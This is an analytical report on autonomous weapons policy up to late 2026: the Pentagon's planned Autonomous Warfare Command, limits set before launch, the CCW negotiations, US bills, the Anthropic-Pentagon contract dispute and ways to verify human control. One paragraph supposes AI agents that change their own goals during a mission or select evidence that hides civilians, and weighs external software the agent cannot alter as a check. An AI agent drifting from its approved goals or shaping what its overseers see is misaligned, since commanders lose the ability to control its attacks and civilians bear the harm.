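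On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial operating capability. Vincent writes that a new command of this kind requires authorisation by law, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* states that the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. It adds that the Senate must confirm the commander and that some of the planned budget powers may need legislation.

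The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned forces on a large scale. Unmanned weapons need not be autonomous, but large numbers create pressure to make them so. If each small drone needs a crew of four, flying 1,000 at once takes 4,000 people, so the command will have a strong reason to want software that lets one person manage many drones. The mission statement Vincent quotes mentions cost, scale and speed but not human judgement. A rival plan from the Senate Armed Services Committee would give a similar command authority to run its own operational tests, so the organisation that wants the drones would also judge whether they were ready.

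### Deciding before launch

The main reply to the argument from speed is that people can decide earlier. Before launch, a commander sets limits on where and how long a weapon may search, what type of target it may attack and how many attacks it may make. The weapon then works at its own speed within those limits, even if its communications link is jammed.

The limits on area and time restrict what the weapon can encounter. Suppose a commander sends a munition over a valley to find rocket launchers, and farm trucks that it might mistake for launchers enter the valley at random, about once every five hours. The chance that at least one truck arrives is about 3% during a ten-minute search and about 70% during a six-hour search. Adding a second valley with the same traffic nearly doubles the chance for the ten-minute search.

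A limit on target type works best for objects that civilians do not own, such as air-defence radars. A limit on the number of attacks restricts the damage that an unforeseen fault can do. If the software mistakes every ambulance for a launcher, a group of 20 munitions limited to two attacks will hit at most two ambulances before someone has to authorise more attacks.

These limits preserve much of what matters in human control, because a commander can take time to set them and can be held accountable for them afterwards. But their effectiveness depends on how accurately the commander predicts what the weapon will encounter.

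This approach loses the ability to respond to change. Suppose the commander approves a two-hour search at two o'clock. At half past two, families fleeing another battle enter the valley. At three, the launcher's crew raise a white flag, and at half past three a ceasefire begins. Each event could make an attack unlawful or pointless, and an attacking crew watching the valley would have to hold fire. The commander may learn of all three events but be unable to send the munition new instructions, so it would keep searching within limits set for circumstances that no longer exist.

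One remedy is to make permission to attack expire. The munition might need a fresh signal every five minutes and fly to a safe area if none arrives. This restores some control, but an enemy could then disable the weapon with a jammer, which is the problem autonomy was supposed to solve. A better rule would let a drone that loses its link continue towards a particular target that an operator had picked seconds earlier, but not begin a new search. This would allow last-mile autonomy and forbid the kind of attack that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. It would also let some real launchers escape, and soldiers might die as a result. A commander could reasonably make an exception for radars and other purely military equipment in an empty area.

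Another remedy is to build more judgement into the weapon. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission in 2014 that doubted whether autonomous weapons could comply with the law. Mail.ru's *Будущему оружию с искусственным интеллектом потребовался моральный кодекс* summarises a 2026 Guardian interview in which he said that the faster pace of war had helped change his mind. He now thinks software can assess whether a target is lawful, whether it is correctly identified and whether civilians would die. A munition that could recognise families and hold fire would be safer than one that could not. But someone would still have to set a limit on deaths for a given target in advance, without knowing how much destroying it would be worth at the time of the strike.

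Setting limits in advance is hardest with AI agents, which can change their own goals during a mission. Davidovic argues that human judgement before deployment then has too little effect on what happens. This objection is serious if the limits are only instructions that the agent interprets, but weaker if separate software that the agent cannot alter blocks any attack outside the approved area or after the approved time. Even then, the commander has to choose the area and time using evidence that the agent did not select. Otherwise, if the agent has overlooked a refugee camp, the commander could include the camp in the approved area.

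## Attempts to make human control a binding rule

Limits that a military sets on where, when and what its weapons may attack protect civilians only as long as it chooses to keep them. The general law of armed conflict covers autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed adding rules on autonomous weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

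### The December 2025 draft

From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts wrote "elements of an instrument", text that states could later turn into a treaty, a political declaration or something in between. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. This includes weapons whose target profile was set by a person, so the munition that searches a valley for rocket launchers would count.

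The draft's central provision is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. States "should" ensure this through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics
- effects that the people responsible can anticipate and control, with limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks
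- no significant change to the mission's parameters by the weapon itself without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

A careful commander would set most of these limits before launch anyway. The draft expressly allowed for attacks that a weapon would "undertake autonomously", and it did not require a person to approve each attack. A treaty with the same wording would therefore have permitted weapons with no human in the loop.

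The draft prohibited the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, but existing law largely does that already. The detailed measures on human control were newer, but the draft worded them more weakly, using "should".

### What the adopted report kept and lost

The experts' last session began on 31 August 2026. They adopted their final report in the early hours of Saturday 5 September, but formally on Friday 4 September, because the chair had stopped the clock so that delegates could finish. The UN's disarmament office lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

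Its text is weaker than the earlier drafts. The table draws on the December text, the July draft as described by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch, and accounts of the final session.

| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
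| Law that applies | International law, especially the law of armed conflict | The same | Law of armed conflict |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Included | Removed |
| Making or acquiring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States must refrain | Prohibited | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not listed | Required | Removed |
| Design and development | Covered | Covered | References removed |

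Human Rights Watch attributes the changes to certain states, including Russia and the United States, that insisted on altering widely supported provisions. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Some of the cuts came in stages. In a transcript of the debate on the 3 September draft (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), Chile regrets that explainability was removed while the other three qualities remain. The report that the group adopted omits those three as well.

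The loss of predictability and reliability probably matters most, because limits set before launch are much less useful if the weapon behaves unpredictably within them. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report still has a general requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. That requirement partly overlaps with predictability and reliability but gives a tester less to measure.

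Accounts differ on how far the report narrowed the applicable law. Human Rights Watch finds that it refers only to international humanitarian law, whereas the chair described it as covering "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is slightly wider. On either reading, the report offers little help if police use an autonomous weapon against a crowd in peacetime. The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, had affirmed that human rights law also applies to these weapons.

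The provision on legal reviews of new weapons seems to have become firmer. Under the December text, states "should" carry out these reviews. Shortly before the report's adoption, Türkiye listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those that use "must". But Türkiye also stated for the record that each "must" only restates obligations a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it does not regard itself as bound by the Protocol's duty to review weapons.

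### Why the word order mattered

Delegates spent much of the final session on whether to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Israel objected to the older phrase because applying "human" to both words could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. It argued that people can also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Britain supported the change because it sees human mechanisms as only one part of the control that a state exercises over its weapons.

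A munition that aborts automatically when it leaves its approved area is an example of what Britain means. No person controls it at that moment, but a programmed rule does. The danger is that a state could count only such software as "control" and confine human judgement to the weapon's design, years before the attack. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session, therefore asked the group to put "human" before both "judgement" and "control". Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

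The delegations were closer on substance than this dispute suggests. Ireland had proposed that people keep the ability to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The ICRC, which wants much stricter rules than Singapore, agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. In its view, people must control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a particular attack.

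The chair also settled an ambiguity in the definition. According to the United Nations transcript, a system is judged by what it can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. A Patriot battery with an "auto-fire" mode would apparently be covered even if its crew always used manual mode. A state therefore cannot evade the definition by promising not to use an automatic mode. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that people have identified, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the weapon chooses. Directive 3000.09 makes almost the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

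### A ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It also proposed limiting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

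Its main argument for the ban is that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also predicts that the weapons will spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

Limiting targets to military objectives by nature addresses the problem of objects whose status changes. If an army borrows a civilian bus to move troops, the bus becomes a lawful target, but it regains its protection when it goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon that received its target profile in the morning may still treat the bus as a target in the afternoon, whereas a tank remains a military object all day. The ICRC says earlier drafts contained this limit and cites the December version, but the wording there was only "military objects", which could include the bus while troops were using it.

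Together the two rules would have forbidden several real weapons or uses. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone could still have searched for tanks by itself, but not for infantry. The rules would also have forbidden the Russian drone that chose targets at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, because a propane tank is not military by nature. Neither rule would have affected Israel's Lavender system, since people approved each strike.

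The strongest argument against a ban on targeting people is military. If autonomous guns are allowed to fire at vehicles but not at soldiers, an enemy can attack on foot, and a small garrison may not have enough people to operate every gun. The state could keep its guns and have an operator approve each shot at a person, which is slower but usually feasible against attackers on foot. This would be harder if the enemy jammed the link to the guns, though a fixed position could often use a cable instead.

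### What states want

Russia considers existing law sufficient and sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. It accepts that human control is important but says each state should decide what form that control takes. This position is consistent, but it would leave nothing for a treaty to settle, because a state is unlikely to fail a standard it sets for itself.

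The United States also opposes binding rules. Türkiye accepted the September report on the understanding that it creates no new obligations and is not a step towards a binding instrument. Türkiye also objected to any reading that would require constant human control.

China's position is harder to classify. It welcomed the report and supports developing rules further within the convention, but told the session it still had concerns about particular paragraphs. Since 2018 it has said it favours a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them so narrowly, for instance as weapons that nobody can switch off once they start, that the ban would cover few weapons anyone wants to build.

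Austria wants a protocol that separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, and argued that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would resolve nothing. In August the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By the end of the September session there were 70, about 55% of the membership. That would have been enough to start negotiations by majority vote, but the CCW requires consensus.

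### The November conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that members start negotiating rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

Drawing on Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates got around this by meeting informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

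The conference president announced a deal early on 21 November. Members will "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of experts will report in 2028. They may also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

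Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported an October resolution calling for negotiations.

Nakamitsu is right that the mandate goes beyond the previous one, since members must now produce an instrument and not just elements of one. But the same states will still have a veto in 2028. Stanciuc reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, and Russia and the United States have now seen that holding out wins concessions.

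Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A majority could then agree on strong rules quickly. But the main military powers might stay out, as China, Russia and the United States did with both treaties. A treaty without them would still bind its members and might make the weapons less acceptable, but it would do little for people in Zaporizhzhia, since Russia would not have joined.

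On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, which Britain plans to pursue through its G20 presidency in 2027. The call fits poorly with Britain's record on weapons. Besides its reported resistance in November, Britain had not joined a statement by 42 states that the draft rules were ready to negotiate, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Burnham could make his call more credible by supporting a binding protocol on weapons. Without one, a general promise of "control" would leave open every question that delegates debated in September.

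### Laws in the United States

A national law does not need Russia's consent, and courts and legislators can enforce it against the government it binds. So far, however, Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons and on waivers of the senior review. These requirements help legislators discover problems but do not make any weapon unlawful.

Several bills introduced or drafted in 2026 would go further. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. Senator Coons's bill and the Senate committee's draft defence bill would turn some existing safeguards, such as monitoring and the senior review, into legal duties.

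Slotkin's bill comes closest to requiring a human in the loop, but its effect would depend on what counts as authorisation. If approving the launch is enough, the munition over the valley would remain lawful. If a person must approve each attack, the bill would ban that munition and, unless it made an exception for them, the automatic guns that protect ships.

The defence bill has the best prospects because Congress passes one every year, whereas most separate bills never get a vote. But committee approval is only an early step, and negotiators from the two chambers often drop provisions that only one chamber supports. When this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, any bills that have not become law will lapse, and their sponsors must introduce them again.

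### Anthropic and the Pentagon

With no law in place, the most specific limit on AI in American autonomous weapons came for a time from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI, which would have removed both limits.

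Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without people, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for either purpose, but that a company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage or spying.

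Anthropic sued in two courts, which at first reached different results. On 26 March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public position. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, made under another statute, while it considered the case. As a result, Anthropic could work for other agencies that spring but remained barred from Pentagon contracts. Both rulings were provisional and concerned how the government may treat a supplier that disagrees with it, so neither could settle whether a language model should control a weapon.

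The Pentagon's argument about authority is serious. Voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, and a commander needs to know that software will not stop working during a battle because its maker disapproves. But a buyer with this concern can normally choose another supplier. The designation went further by pressuring other military contractors to avoid Anthropic too.

Other suppliers accepted different terms. xAI agreed to any lawful use. In February 2025, Google had already dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order against Anthropic. The agreement bars the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and it keeps the models in the cloud, so they cannot run on a drone.

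OpenAI's clause sounds similar to Anthropic's but depends on what the policy requires, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI has said that its contract refers to the policies as they stood when it signed, so a later, looser directive would not loosen the contract. The rule that models stay in the cloud may limit the Pentagon more than this clause does, since a drone that has lost its link cannot use a model in a data centre.

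Government policy has moved towards the Pentagon's view. NSPM-11, President Trump's June memorandum, calls for AI that respects the chain of command. This could simply mean that software must obey orders, but after the dispute with Anthropic, suppliers will probably also take it to mean that their own terms should not block a commander's lawful orders.

### Whether a contract can do the work of law

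A contract can set limits long before a legislature or a conference agrees on any. The supplier often knows better than the buyer where its model fails. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may also be able to block a forbidden use, which a treaty cannot do by itself.

A contract binds only the parties that signed it. If Anthropic refuses to let Claude choose targets, the Pentagon can ask another company. It can also download a model that its maker has published, and then there may be no supplier able to refuse. The family of someone killed in breach of the contract generally cannot sue under it, because they aren't a party to it. If the work is classified, most of the supplier's staff may never learn how the military uses the model.

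The limit also applies only to the use it describes. Claude was still being used through Maven when the war against Iran began, the day after the order against Anthropic. This did not break Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons, because people approved the strikes, including the one on the school at Minab. There is no public evidence that Claude was to blame for that error, but the case shows that a contract can exclude fully autonomous weapons without addressing hurried human approval of a bad target.

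A supplier's terms therefore work best as a temporary safeguard. They would be more useful if Congress required the Pentagon to publish them with secret details removed, because legislators could then see which limits the Pentagon had accepted from one company and rejected from another. Companies would probably object that rivals could copy their terms. A law that set the same minimum for every supplier would remove most of that problem, and no company would lose business by insisting on that minimum.

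### How an outsider could check

A binding rule on human control would still need some way to detect violations. The wreckage from a drone strike will usually look the same whether or not an operator approved the attack. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an attack.

Physical evidence can sometimes show that no person approved a weapon's choice of target in flight. In Zaporizhzhia, for example, the drone had no antenna, so nobody could have done so. But the presence of an antenna shows only that someone could have approved the attack, not that anyone did.

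Logs could fill part of this gap. In 2013 the arms-control researchers Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to keep them secret and still make them hard to falsify. The control station would record what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and when. Software would turn the record into a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the record. The state would keep the record and give an international body only the hash. If another country later disputed an attack, the state would show the record to investigators, who would compute its hash again and compare it with the one the international body held.

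The security objection is that logs reveal how well sensors work and how crews fight. A hash avoids much of this problem, because nobody can reconstruct a video from a few dozen characters. A stream of hashes might show how often a force attacks, but the state could send one a day that covers everything. However, a matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the state handed over the hash, so a daily schedule would give officials up to a day to add a false approval. They could also leave an attack out of the log, although that would be risky if the victims had kept the wreckage.

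Investigators could also use logs to work out how long an operator had for each approval. If a log recorded 40 approvals in two minutes, the operator had an average of three seconds for each, whatever the rules required.

**Incident investigations** start from a particular attack, so they don't need permanent access to anyone's weapons. Under the December draft, states "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate possible violations. The weakness is that these mechanisms are internal, so the armed force that made the error also decides what to publish. American officials planned to hold back the Minab report until after an election.

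An outside body would be more credible. Additional Protocol I created one, the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which began work in 1991. It generally needs the consent of the states concerned, and it carried out its first investigation only in 2017. Governments at war fear that investigators will learn, and perhaps leak, how their weapons find targets. A state could let a few cleared experts from neutral countries see the evidence and publish only whether a person had approved the attack. The public would have to trust experts whose evidence it could not see, but that is better than trusting only the accused state.

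**Published review procedures** are the easiest measure to adopt. The December draft encouraged states to exchange their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Türkiye insisted in September that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. That objection is reasonable for the data, because an enemy who knew which images had trained a weapon could design better decoys. It is a weak argument against publishing who sits on a review panel, how many trials a weapon must pass, or who can grant a waiver. This information would let outsiders compare procedures, though a state might not follow the procedure it publishes.

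Inspection is the most intrusive measure and works less well for software than for older weapons. Inspectors who count missiles can be fairly sure the number will be the same next week. But after they find 1,000 drones set to require human approval, the owner could install different software on all of them that evening.

Inspectors could learn more if the rule concerned hardware. Suppose a treaty required a sealed component that prevents a drone from detonating its warhead without a coded signal from an operator. If 5% of the 1,000 drones lacked the component, a random check of 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such drone. But the check would cover only the drones the state chose to declare, and factories that turn out thousands of cheap drones a month could easily hide some.

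States would object that inspectors might learn how the coded signal works and help an enemy block it. The chemical weapons treaty deals with a similar fear through "managed access", which lets a host cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. Managed access would be harder here because inspectors need to examine the component that the host most wants to hide. The component would also make a drone useless whenever an enemy jammed its link, so the armies that face the most jamming would be the least likely to accept it.

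An advantage of the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people is that investigators who recover a weapon can look for a human target profile in its software. They would have to read the code carefully, because a drone that holds its fire when children are nearby also needs software that recognises people, and that software may differ by only one line from software that attacks them.
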